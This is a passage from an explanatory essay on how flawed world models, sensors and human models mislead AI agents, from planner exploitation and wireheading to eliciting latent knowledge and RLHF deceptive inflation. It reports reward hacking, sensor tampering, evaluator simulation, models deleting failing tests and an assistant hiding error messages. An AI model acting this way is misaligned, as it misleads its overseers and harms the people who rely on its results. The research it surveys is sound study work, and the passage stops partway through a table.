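For a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. If the model error δ is 0.01, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/0.1 = 11 steps. If δ is 0.0001, it is 1 + 1/0.01 = 101 steps. Making the model 100 times more accurate lets the agent plan only about nine times further ahead.

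The formula comes from a limit on how badly the model can misjudge a single policy. If h is the effective horizon, the predicted and true totals differ by at most:

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

An ε-reversal requires a gap of more than ε in each direction, so the errors about the two policies must total more than 2ε. They can total at most 2B, so a reversal is impossible when B is no larger than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon.

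The paper also gives a case that reaches the limit exactly. An agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 at each step. One action keeps it there, while the other has a chance δ of moving it permanently to a state with no reward. The model swaps the two actions, so the agent always picks the risky one. With an error of 0.01, the agent gets a total reward of 10 out of a possible 11 over a horizon of 11, and 50.5 out of a possible 101 over a horizon of 101.

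The formula is hard to use as a safety guarantee because δ is the largest error anywhere, and a learned model may be completely wrong about an action absent from its training data. If δ is 1, the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is only two steps. Even that tolerance is large, since it equals the full difference between the best and worst reward at a single step. For the water agency, whose utilities run from −100 to 10, it would mean tolerating a reversal of 110 points, when using the poisonous treatment lost only 18.

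Actual reversals can, however, be much smaller than the limit. The paper compares several models of a three-state environment at an effective horizon of 10. One has an error of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, although the formula allows up to 8.79. Another has a smaller error, 0.64, but a larger reversal, 4.35. The harm depends on which policies the error favours as well as on the size of the error.

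### Small errors in linear programs

Optimization can magnify small errors even without learning or a sequence of steps. Companies plan production with linear programs, which maximize a weighted sum of quantities subject to limits on other weighted sums. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski studied 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard test collection, and found that slight changes to the data could make an optimal solution severely violate its constraints (*Robust Solutions of Linear Programming Problems Contaminated with Uncertain Data*, 2000).

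A small made-up example shows how this can happen. A factory makes x tonnes of a product at a profit of 2 per tonne, and each tonne leaves one tonne of acid. It can buy up to 1,000 tonnes of neutralizer, y, at a cost of 1 per tonne. Each tonne of neutralizer removes one tonne of acid, and the factory may release at most one tonne. The program is:

maximize 2x − y, subject to x − y ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1,000

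The best plan is to buy all 1,000 tonnes of neutralizer and make 1,001 tonnes of product. If each tonne of product really leaves 1.001 tonnes of acid, the factory releases 1,002.001 − 1,000 = 2.001 tonnes, about twice the legal limit, because of an error of 0.1 percent. If the factory had made one tonne of product and bought no neutralizer, the same error would have put it over the limit by only 0.1 percent. The optimizer chose a plan in which two large quantities nearly cancel, which made the plan very sensitive to a small error in either one.

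### When a longer search gives a worse plan

The best-known early case of model exploitation is in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to predict a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player, then trained a small controller entirely inside the predictions. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the predicted monsters from shooting or extinguished fireballs as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), explains that such a controller usually fails because it visits states unlike those in the model's training data, and the model's predictions for those states are wrong.

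The model had a temperature setting that controlled how random its predictions were. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model never shot, whatever the controller did. A controller trained at this setting usually got a perfect score of 2,100 in the model, but did worse in the real game than a random policy, which averages 210. Raising the temperature made the model harder to exploit, although too much randomness made the game too difficult to learn.

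Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, reported that using several learned models, and only for short runs, was enough to prevent exploitation. This fits the safe-horizon result, since errors have less time to accumulate in a short run.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (November 2026), Tian, Wen and Li measured the problem much more systematically by running standard planners on world models that other researchers had released. In a task called Wall, an agent has to get through a door into another room. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted final view is closest to a picture of the goal, and uses those to generate the next 300. It normally repeats this 30 times. After every round, the researchers carried out the current plan in a simulator and scored the result with the planner's own objective, so the predicted and true scores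 differed only because of prediction errors.

The success rate on 148 problems peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds of planning, then fell to 39 percent after 30 rounds and 28 percent after 60, even though the predicted distance from the goal kept falling. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52 percent of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. The researchers could compare the failing plan with the earlier successful one in 61 of these problems, and the model rated the failing plan higher in all of them.

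Tian and colleagues also traced the errors on Wall to a mismatch in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated how far actions would move the agent, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. When the researchers corrected the positions and retrained the model, success rose from 39 to 82 percent and the share of lost problems fell from 52 to 5 percent. Retraining on the uncorrected positions gave only 42 percent success in a smaller test of 50 problems. Because the goal and the planner stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the bad predictions caused the failures.

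The effect varied widely across the 13 tested combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost 14 to 68 percent of the problems they had solved at some point. The other six lost at most 8 percent, and two lost none. An imperfect model can therefore be good enough for a particular task and planner, as the delivery robot's was.

The failures were hard to detect from the predictions. On Wall, the predicted score was no better than chance at separating failing plans from successful ones. All but one of the failing plans ended in a predicted state that looked as realistic as a real image. Keeping actions within the range of the training data helped on Wall but reduced success on two other tasks. In one of these, where a robot arm had to move a cube, most of the failing plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model mispredicted.

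Checking a plan's actions against its predicted states did help. A small network took pairs of successive predicted states and estimated which actions would lead from one to the other. The planner then penalized plans whose actions did not match these estimates. This raised success on Wall from 39 to 76 percent without any change to the world model. The check brought no significant gain where planners already lost few problems, and in one case success dropped from 67 to 52 percent.

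It also helped to stop the planner after 10 rounds and let it make a second plan if the first failed, which solved 88 percent of the Wall problems. But replanning works only if the agent survives its first mistake and detects it. In the water agency example, people would already have been drinking the poisoned water by the time the agent made a second plan.

These planners sampled their plans at random, but others follow the gradient of the predicted score. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how this search also pushes the model into states that were rare or absent in its training data, where its errors are large. The paper's remedy is to run the resulting plans in a simulator and train the model on the outcomes.

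### Robots that practise on predicted video

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly trained robots inside models that predict video. The robot's policy is usually a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy proposes an action, the world model generates the next frames, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next action. A small error in an early frame can therefore affect every later frame and action.

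In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies this way for LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. As training went on, success in the predicted video could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, because the changed policy was taking actions that were rare in the model's training data. They then collected new runs from the improved policy and retrained the model on them, which brought the two success rates closer together.

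Part of the original gap may have come from the reward, since the separate network that judged whether each predicted image showed success could also have made mistakes. A comparison of training data gives more direct evidence of errors in the predictions. With 2,500 runs from the original policy, the final success rate across two groups of tasks was 77.5 percent. It was 82.5 percent when 1,000 of those runs were replaced with runs from the improved policy, which covered more of what that policy was doing.

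Practising in a flawed model still helped overall. On LIBERO, policies that had seen only one demonstration per task started with an average success rate of 40.5 percent. Reinforcement learning on 2,500 runs in LIBERO itself raised this to 44.6 percent. WMPO, an earlier method that trained a video model on the same number of runs and then practised inside it, reached 50.9 percent. Jiang and colleagues reached 69.5 percent by refreshing the model and starting some practice runs near critical moments, so that errors had less time to build up. They also tested both methods on two real robot arms, with three tasks each and 30 trials per task.

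| Robot arm | Starting policy | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| AgileX Piper | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

*HaWMPO* (2026) accounted for unrealistic predictions during training and averaged 63.7 percent on three groups of LIBERO tasks, 6.9 percentage points more than WMPO.

Prediction errors do the most damage when they make bad policies look good, and video models seem prone to errors of this kind. *DreamTrue* (2026) fed robot movements from four existing policies into several world models and compared the predicted outcomes with those in a physics simulator. The older models overestimated success most for policies that usually failed, because they showed the robot completing grasps that it had missed in the simulator. Nobody had optimized the four policies against these world models, so optimization did not cause the bias. A policy trained inside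 such a model could earn rewards for grasps that would actually miss.

The gap between predicted and real success can be large. *PiL-World* (2026) measured an average gap of 63.2 percentage points across three tasks for an earlier model, and reduced it to 12.0 points with a new model.

*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) reports the clearest test on a real robot. It compares a policy trained in a world model with one trained in a repaired version of the same model, running each 50 times in each of four scenes. The objects started in the same places for both policies, and the operator did not know which policy was running. Success rose from 46.0 to 76.5 percent overall, and from 14 to 62 percent in a two-step task with a cup and a banana. Better predictions clearly produced better policies, but the result does not show how many of the original failures were exploitation, since a policy can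 also do badly because it learned too little from a poor model.

The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) identifies model exploitation as the failure mode of this kind of training. One precaution is to discard predictions that look unreliable, but the survey notes that a strict filter throws away useful practice and a loose one lets in states that the model cannot predict.

### Language agents and simulated users

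Developers of language agents also use predicted worlds. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models that predict what a computer terminal or other environment would return, so that an agent can practise without the real environment. For an agent that deals with customers, developers often use another language model to play the customer by predicting what a person would say.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, found that an agent can exploit such a simulated user. They trained agents to handle requests in areas such as retail and air travel, and rewarded them for leaving a database in the correct final state. Persuasive conversation could not earn this reward directly, but the agent could learn which phrases led the simulated user to give extra hints or more favourable replies.

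The researchers varied the simulated user's temperature, much as Ha and Schmidhuber had done with their Doom model. At a temperature of 0.1, the user's replies were predictable, and the agent's training reward rose faster and higher than at 1.0. But on a separate benchmark, the agent trained with the predictable user got worse, while the other maintained its performance. The benchmark's users were also simulated, so the experiment does not show how either agent would perform with real customers.

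### Asking people whether a prediction is realistic

Human feedback can make exploitation worse if people answer the wrong question. Suppose a maze-solving agent's world model wrongly predicts that it can pass through walls. One predicted route goes through a wall and reaches the goal in three steps, while another goes round the wall and takes seven. A person asked which route is better may well choose the shorter one, even though they would probably choose the longer one if asked which is more realistic.

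Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use the second question to correct the model. Each comparison trains the model to give the realistic sequence a higher probability. If ℓ(σ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to sequence σ, then the predicted chance that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ is:

P(σ₀ preferred to σ₁) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ(σ₀) − ℓ(σ₁)))

Training adjusts the model so that these predictions match the answers. This resembles the usual way of learning a reward function from human feedback, except that the answers change the agent's beliefs about what will happen rather than its goals.

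One comparison provides little information about a whole world model. Models trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match or beat models trained on 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and selects comparisons mainly from states where the predictions of several copies of the model differ. In 10-by-10 mazes, the original models predicted 87.6 percent of transitions correctly. Accuracy rose to 93.2 percent after 1,600 randomly chosen comparisons and to 97.2 percent after 1,600 chosen by RENEW. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 random comparisons made the model worse, while those chosen by RENEW improved it.

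These results come from ideal conditions, because the answers came from a program that knew the true transitions, and real people would make mistakes. The researchers also measured how accurate the models were but did not test whether planners did better with them. As Wall showed, a planner can do badly by choosing plans that depend on the errors that remain. The method also works only for errors that people can recognize. Anyone can see that a robot should not pass through a wall, but a false prediction that the water agency's treatment will produce clean water would look realistic.

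Another approach is to search for the model's errors deliberately. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) rewarded a Minecraft policy for finding actions whose results a world model predicted badly, then trained the model on what really happened. The improved model did better on new tasks than one given the same amount of extra training on ordinary play. The search had to stay close to normal human play, because a policy that could stray far from it mostly swung the camera around, which produced large errors that were of little use for training. The method also depends on running the actions in the real game to see their results. Doing the same outside a game would be unacceptable if an action might poison a city's water.

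## What happens when the agent is mistaken about its sensors?

An agent that plans with a flawed world model might still notice when its plan goes wrong, but only through sensor readings and human feedback. It interprets both with its observation model, the part of the world model that describes how they depend on the state of the world. If the observation model is wrong, each new reading can make the agent more confident of something false.

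### Three agents with the same reading

Suppose the water agency's purity sensor reads "clean" even though the treatment has poisoned the supply. What the agent does next depends on its values and its beliefs about the sensor.

- An agent that values the reading has a utility function that counts "clean" readings. It continues the treatment, and would do so even if it knew the water was poisoned.
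- A trusting agent values clean water but wrongly believes that the sensor is accurate. It continues because it thinks the water is safe.
- A doubtful agent values clean water and knows that the reading can be wrong. It gives the reading limited weight and may pay for another test.

Only the agent that trusts its sensor makes a pure world-model error. The agent that doubts its sensor may choose badly because it lacks information, but its beliefs about the sensor are sound. The agent that values the reading itself may have a perfect world model, because its fault is in its utility function.

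People often confuse this last agent with the trusting one, since both keep poisoning the supply while the display shows "clean". But if told that the sensor is broken, the trusting agent would stop the treatment, while the other would carry on and might use the information to keep the display at "clean".

### A sensor stuck on "clean"

Suppose the treatment's safety depends on the chemistry of the local water. The agent correctly puts the chance of poisoning at 20 percent and first tries the treatment in a tank. A working sensor would always read "clean" if the water were safe, and would read "clean" one time in ten if it were poisoned. The agent's sensor is stuck, so it reads "clean" whatever is in the tank.

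Bayes' rule gives the effect of one "clean" reading:

new odds of poison = old odds × P("clean" | poisoned) / P("clean" | safe)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It is 1/1 for the stuck sensor, so an agent that knows the sensor is stuck stays at 20 percent after any number of readings. An agent that trusts the sensor uses 0.1/1, so the odds it assigns to poison fall tenfold with each reading.

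| "Clean" readings | Trusting agent's chance of poison | Doubtful agent's (20% chance that the sensor is stuck) | Chance if the agent knows the sensor is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 6.5% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 4.9% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 4.8% | 20% |

With the utilities used earlier, the treatment scores higher than the status quo if the chance of poison is below 3.6 percent under u1, or 1.9 percent under u2. After two readings, the trusting agent prefers the treatment under both hypotheses, so no prior over the two would change its choice. If u1 is correct, the trusting agent loses 18 points on average, the same as the agent with the false prediction. Unlike that agent, it had correct beliefs about the treatment until it consulted the sensor.

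The doubtful agent's estimate never falls below 4.8 percent, however many readings it takes, because a stuck sensor would explain them all. It therefore keeps the status quo, and under u1 it would give up as much as 3.8 points for a reliable laboratory test. The trusting agent would give up only 0.03 points for the test after three readings.

An agent that knows its sensor is stuck still lacks the information a working sensor would provide. If it started with the false estimate of 0.1 percent, it would keep that estimate and still use the treatment.

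### The delusion box

The best-known formal treatment of false inputs concerns agents that value the sensor reading itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. The box applies a function to each observation before the agent receives it. The agent can choose any function, including one that ignores the environment.

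A reinforcement learning agent, whose observations include a reward between 0 and 1, sets the box to output a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and possibly at lower values of P. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

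Two other agents also use the box. One has a goal defined by its observations and feeds itself the shortest sequence that counts as success. Another gets utility from predicting its inputs correctly, so it makes them trivially predictable. Ring and Orseau's fourth agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It has no lasting use for the box, which can return only what the agent has put into it.

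None of these agents has a false belief about the delusion box, despite its name. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists, and this accurate knowledge lets it exploit the box. Spreading the agent's value prior over many utility functions of its observations would not help, because their average is also a function of its observations.

Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their own brains. One remedy is to define utility on the state of the world as the agent models it. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) defends this remedy but points out that it requires an accurate model. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair, even though he has no wish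 to deceive himself and nothing is wrong with his values.

### Learning values from a reward signal

Designers may not know how to write a utility function over states of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, therefore have the agent treat its reward as evidence about which utility function is correct. The agent has beliefs B about the results of its actions and the rewards it will observe, and beliefs C about utility functions. The value of an action a is:

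V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

where the sum runs over states s, observed rewards r and utility functions u.

This alone does not prevent wireheading. In their example, a chess agent can reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose the game. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to another, under which a loss is worth +1. It chooses to lose and to fix its reward sensor at 1. Only the second function assigns 1 to a loss, so the agent expects to become certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0.

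The chess agent correctly predicts that its sensor will read 1, but it mistakenly treats a reward it has faked as evidence about values. Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent to actions that preserve consistency. In every state the action might produce, the probability the agent assigns to observing each reward must match the probability implied by its value hypotheses. Faking the reward breaks this rule because the agent is certain it will observe a 1, while its value hypotheses assign that reward a probability of only 1/3. For the remaining actions, the value simplifies to Dewey's rule, with each utility function weighted by its current probability C(u).

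Losing is now worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, so the agent no longer prefers to lose. In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with a faked maximum reward. The restriction usually left the new agent with only states where the reward was not faked.

The new agent still relies on the predictions in B(s | a). The theory also assumes that the reward sensor is accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it, so it doesn't cover a sensor that was stuck all along. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter considered giving the agent a correct model of how observed rewards depend on true ones. They thought this would probably solve wireheading directly, but feared that such a model would be too hard to specify in most settings.

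### Corrupted rewards and independent sources

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) allow the observed reward to be wrong without any tampering. In each state, an unknown corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. They measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the facts from the start.

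If any reward function and any corruption are possible, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. Every possible world has a mirror world, where each true reward R becomes 1 − R and the corruption changes to produce the same observations. The agent cannot tell which world it is in, so it behaves identically in both, and any true reward it gains in one it misses in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. For example, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes.

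A second theorem adds the favourable assumptions that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. Even so, an agent that uses the reward only as evidence can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The regret can be this high because the agent settles on one state after visiting them all, and in some possible world that would produce the same observations, that state is the worst one.

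This is a worst case. The agent still does as well as any agent could on average over its own prior, so the theorem matters most when that prior gives too little weight to the bad world.

Additional sources of evidence can remove the problem. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot check the reading in the shower from anywhere else. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent can learn the true rewards if it can also observe them from other states, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower. If at most q states give corrupt readings, the agent must be able to observe each reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, in which case a majority vote always gives the right answer.

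By the same reasoning, the water agency needs three laboratories if at most one can be wrong. But that limit is itself a belief about the sensors, and it can be mistaken. If all three laboratories use the same faulty reagent, they can agree on a false result and make the agent more confident in it.

The theorems also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and that only the reward can be corrupt. Under these assumptions, the water agent would know that the supply was poisoned and be unsure only how bad that was. The paper leaves open what happens when the agent's information about the state is corrupt.

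### When the model may know what the sensors miss

In other cases, people lack information that the AI system already has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. That video might show a safe diamond because those actions interfere with the camera.

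To predict the video correctly, the model must somehow represent what happened to the camera, so it contains the information that the picture is false. The problem is to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions, to include this information in its answers.

An obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well:

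- A direct translator converts the model's own representation into human terms. If the model tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag".
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.

They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator even scores better in training, because it reproduces those mistakes.

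More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they do not want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that defeat every sensor, and people would have to keep adding more to guard against their own AI. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but most of the proposals explored approaches the group had already considered.

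Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that the ambiguity remains even if every answer in training is marked correctly. Suppose the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training, and the training method does not favor any one of the agents that perform equally well. Then training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent simulates the evaluator. The first result shows only that a bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is. It also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings.

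Honesty here means reporting what the agent believes is most likely, so eliciting an agent's knowledge cannot reveal a fact that the agent has got wrong. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather agent that learns its wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". A capable agent then answers from its other measurements or from its prior. The water agency's trusting agent does not know that its sensor is stuck, so it would honestly report clean water.

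### Tests on language models

In recent tests, researchers usually train a language model to hide something they already know, then check whether a method can reveal it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying they knew it. Models in one family wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers scored each method by whether it helped another model guess the secret. In all three settings, the most effective methods needed no access to the model's internals.

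*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to report on its own conduct through an alternate personality. On a model that Anthropic had built to exploit flaws in its reward, the method identified this behaviour with 96.0 percent accuracy, although the method's training had included no examples of it. On familiar topics, the method reached 93.9 percent accuracy on the model Qwen3-14B, compared with 88.2 percent for linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

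Probes face the same ambiguity as the reporter. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted on cases where a model answers truthfully. The correct answer and the model's answer are identical in those cases, so a probe may learn to detect either one. The model's knowledge can often still be recovered when it answers falsely. In a 2024 study the paper cites, probes of this kind on the model's middle layers usually still gave the correct answer when the model answered falsely, while those on later layers sometimes gave the model's false answer. Probes fitted with the correct answers for the false cases recovered the knowledge nearly as well as in truthful cases, but people don't have those answers in the vault example.

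*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes showing the model many levels of oversight during training, each labelled by quality, then asking it at deployment to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model generalizing beyond the evaluators used in training.

The accuracy figures are encouraging when the model has the knowledge, but the researchers either planted the secrets or chose questions whose answers they could check. These tests do not cover a model that has been wrong about its sensors from the start.

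### Can training point a system at the world?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In item 19, he argues more broadly that there is no known way to use loss functions, sensory inputs or rewards to make a system's goal refer to particular things in the world. He thinks training can only aim the system at "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward". For example, nobody knows a function of webcam images that gives a high score only when the world behind the camera is safe. Yudkowsky allows that a system might come to care about the world by accident, as humans partly did.

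Item 19 concerns an agent that values the sensor reading rather than the clean water. Even if designers solved that problem, an agent that wanted clean water would still need a correct observation model to tell whether it had any. Yudkowsky considers false beliefs easier to fix than bad goals because false beliefs lead to predictions that turn out wrong, but an agent that trusts the stuck sensor never gets a reading that surprises it.

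Critics returned to item 19 in 2026 with current language models in mind. One found it odd to suppose that a system could carry out vast engineering projects and still care only about its sense data. A defender answered that such a system would take over its inputs instead of doing the work. Others stressed that Yudkowsky's claim is about what designers can reliably bring about, so a system that happened to care about the world would not refute it.

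Another critic pointed out that newer models delete failing software tests to get a passing result less often than earlier models did, and took this as evidence that training can shift a model's preferences towards real success. But frontier models still often pursue the appearance of success, and a model that had only learned which tricks its evaluators catch would also delete fewer tests. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need cases where a false success passes every check the model knows about, and where they can find out independently whether the work was done.

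## How do wrong beliefs about the world distort what the agent learns about values?

An agent can learn what people value by watching what they do or asking for feedback. To interpret this evidence, it needs a model of what those people saw, believed and were able to do. This model is part of the agent's observation model, as are its beliefs about its sensors. If the model is wrong, the agent misinterprets the evidence and gives more weight to the wrong hypotheses about what people value.

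### The blocked road

Suppose a woman drives to work by the shortest road. On some mornings the city closes the road, and she finds out only when she reaches the barrier and has to turn back. An agent that will later plan her journeys watches her drive. It reads the city's closure notices and wrongly assumes that she reads them too.

The agent gives 95 percent probability to the hypothesis that she wants to arrive quickly and 5 percent to the hypothesis that she likes driving up this road, blocked or not. It expects someone in a hurry who knows about the closure to take the road 5 percent of the time, by mistake, and someone who likes the road to take it 90 percent of the time. Each trip to the barrier therefore multiplies the odds that she likes the road by 0.9/0.05, or 18.

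She actually believes the road is open, so she would take it 90 percent of the time even if she only wanted to arrive quickly. The correct multiplier is therefore 1, so her trips are not evidence that she likes the road.

| Trips to the barrier | Agent assumes she knew | Agent gives 20% chance that she never knows | Agent knows that she never knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 49% | 18% | 5% |
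| 2 | 94% | 21% | 5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 21% | 5% |

*The agent's probability that she likes the blocked road.*

After three trips, the agent that assumes she knew the road was blocked would plan a route to the barrier and expect her to be pleased. It correctly predicts where each road leads, so its prediction loss is zero and all of its loss counts as value loss. A broad value prior does not prevent this error, because it includes the possibility that she likes the blocked road. Without that possibility, the agent would have had to treat her trips as mistakes.

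The water agency could make the same mistake. If residents keep drinking poisoned water because nobody has told them it is poisoned, an agent that assumes they know may conclude that they don't mind the poison.

The agent that is unsure what she knows has to infer her values and her beliefs together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives the general formula, which in simplified form is:

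P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) · P(beliefs) · P(actions | goal, beliefs)

This agent stops at 21 percent because ignorance and a liking for the road explain the trips equally well, and further trips cannot distinguish between them. The paper then simplifies the formula by assuming that the person being watched knows the true state of the world, the same assumption that misleads this agent.

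### Misspecified models of people

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, the usual methods assume that people act optimally or make random errors of a few standard kinds. Real behaviour is much more complicated, so these assumptions may lead to systematic errors.

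In a post for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe three things an agent can get wrong about a person:

- Her options. If the agent thinks she could have done something that was impossible for her, it may conclude that she strongly prefers not to do it.
- Her information. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may seem to want a walk instead of a drink.
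- Her plans. Someone who studies every night to pass an exam may seem to enjoy studying.

In their worked example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to the task mattering less to her than the effort it takes. When she finally does the work, the model explains all her behavior as noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly its starting value. A second model allows that she may give too much weight to the present, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

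A model can predict a person's behavior accurately and still be wrong about her values. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her behavior correctly 99 percent of the time. A model that includes her goal but has a few small errors could easily score lower. The difference becomes obvious only when a shortcut to the goal appears and the first model predicts that she will ignore it.

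*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a limit of an early method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. The method matches certain long-run averages of an expert's behaviour, which is enough to imitate the expert but not to identify a unique reward function.

### Learning what a person believes

If false beliefs explain a person's odd behaviour, an agent could try to learn those beliefs before inferring the person's values. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this in two stages in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They first observed a person doing tasks with known goals, and looked for beliefs about the effects of her actions under which her behaviour would be close to optimal. They then used those beliefs to infer what she wanted in new tasks.

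A single known task is not enough, because anything she does is consistent with her expecting every action to take her straight to the goal. The researchers therefore used several tasks with different goals. They also tried assuming that her beliefs resemble the true rules.

For the driver, a known task might be an emergency trip to hospital, when she certainly wants to arrive quickly. If she drives to the barrier on two such trips, the agent that gave a 20 percent chance that she does not know the road is blocked raises it to about 99 percent. After it then updates on the three trips in the table, it gives a probability of about 5 percent that she likes the blocked road.

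In a simulated grid world, a standard method failed to learn the rewards of a user who had false beliefs about how the controls worked. The same method learned the rewards accurately when an earlier stage recovered the user's beliefs and the method used them. A method that inferred rewards and beliefs together did better than random guessing but much worse than the two-stage method.

The researchers then tested the first stage on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The players' actions made more sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. A program used this finding to work out where each player was trying to go, then chose controls that would take the craft there. With this help, the rate of successful landings rose significantly and players crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried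 out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is good evidence that a model of people's false beliefs can be useful, but weaker evidence about values, because the study with real players did not test whether the method could learn their reward functions. The models of belief were also small, with at most seven parameters in tasks like this one.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

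Developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, developers fit a reward function to those comparisons, and the system learns to maximize it. False beliefs can corrupt this feedback. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but people watching the video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

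Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what standard RLHF learns in such cases. Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and let o(s) be what the person sees of it. If B(s′ | o(s)) is the probability she then gives to another sequence s′, her feedback reflects:

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

A system that assumes she saw everything mistakes G_obs for G, so it learns to produce events that look good to her. If she knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, its average apparent value would equal its average true value. Otherwise the two can differ, and the paper defines two resulting failures by comparison with the truly best policy:

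- Deceptive inflation. The system makes people overestimate its results more, and so appears to do better.
- Overjustification. The system makes people underestimate its results less, but at a cost in true value.

If what happened fully determines what people see, a policy that RLHF ranks above the truly best one must show at least one of these failures.

In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install a second package. Installing the drivers alone is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. If the second installation fails, the total is −4, and hiding the error message lowers it by a further r. When the log contains no message about the second package, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. In this example, r = 5 and the second installation has an even chance of succeeding.

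| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value if the user gives a hidden failure 20% | Apparent value if she gives it 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the package and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
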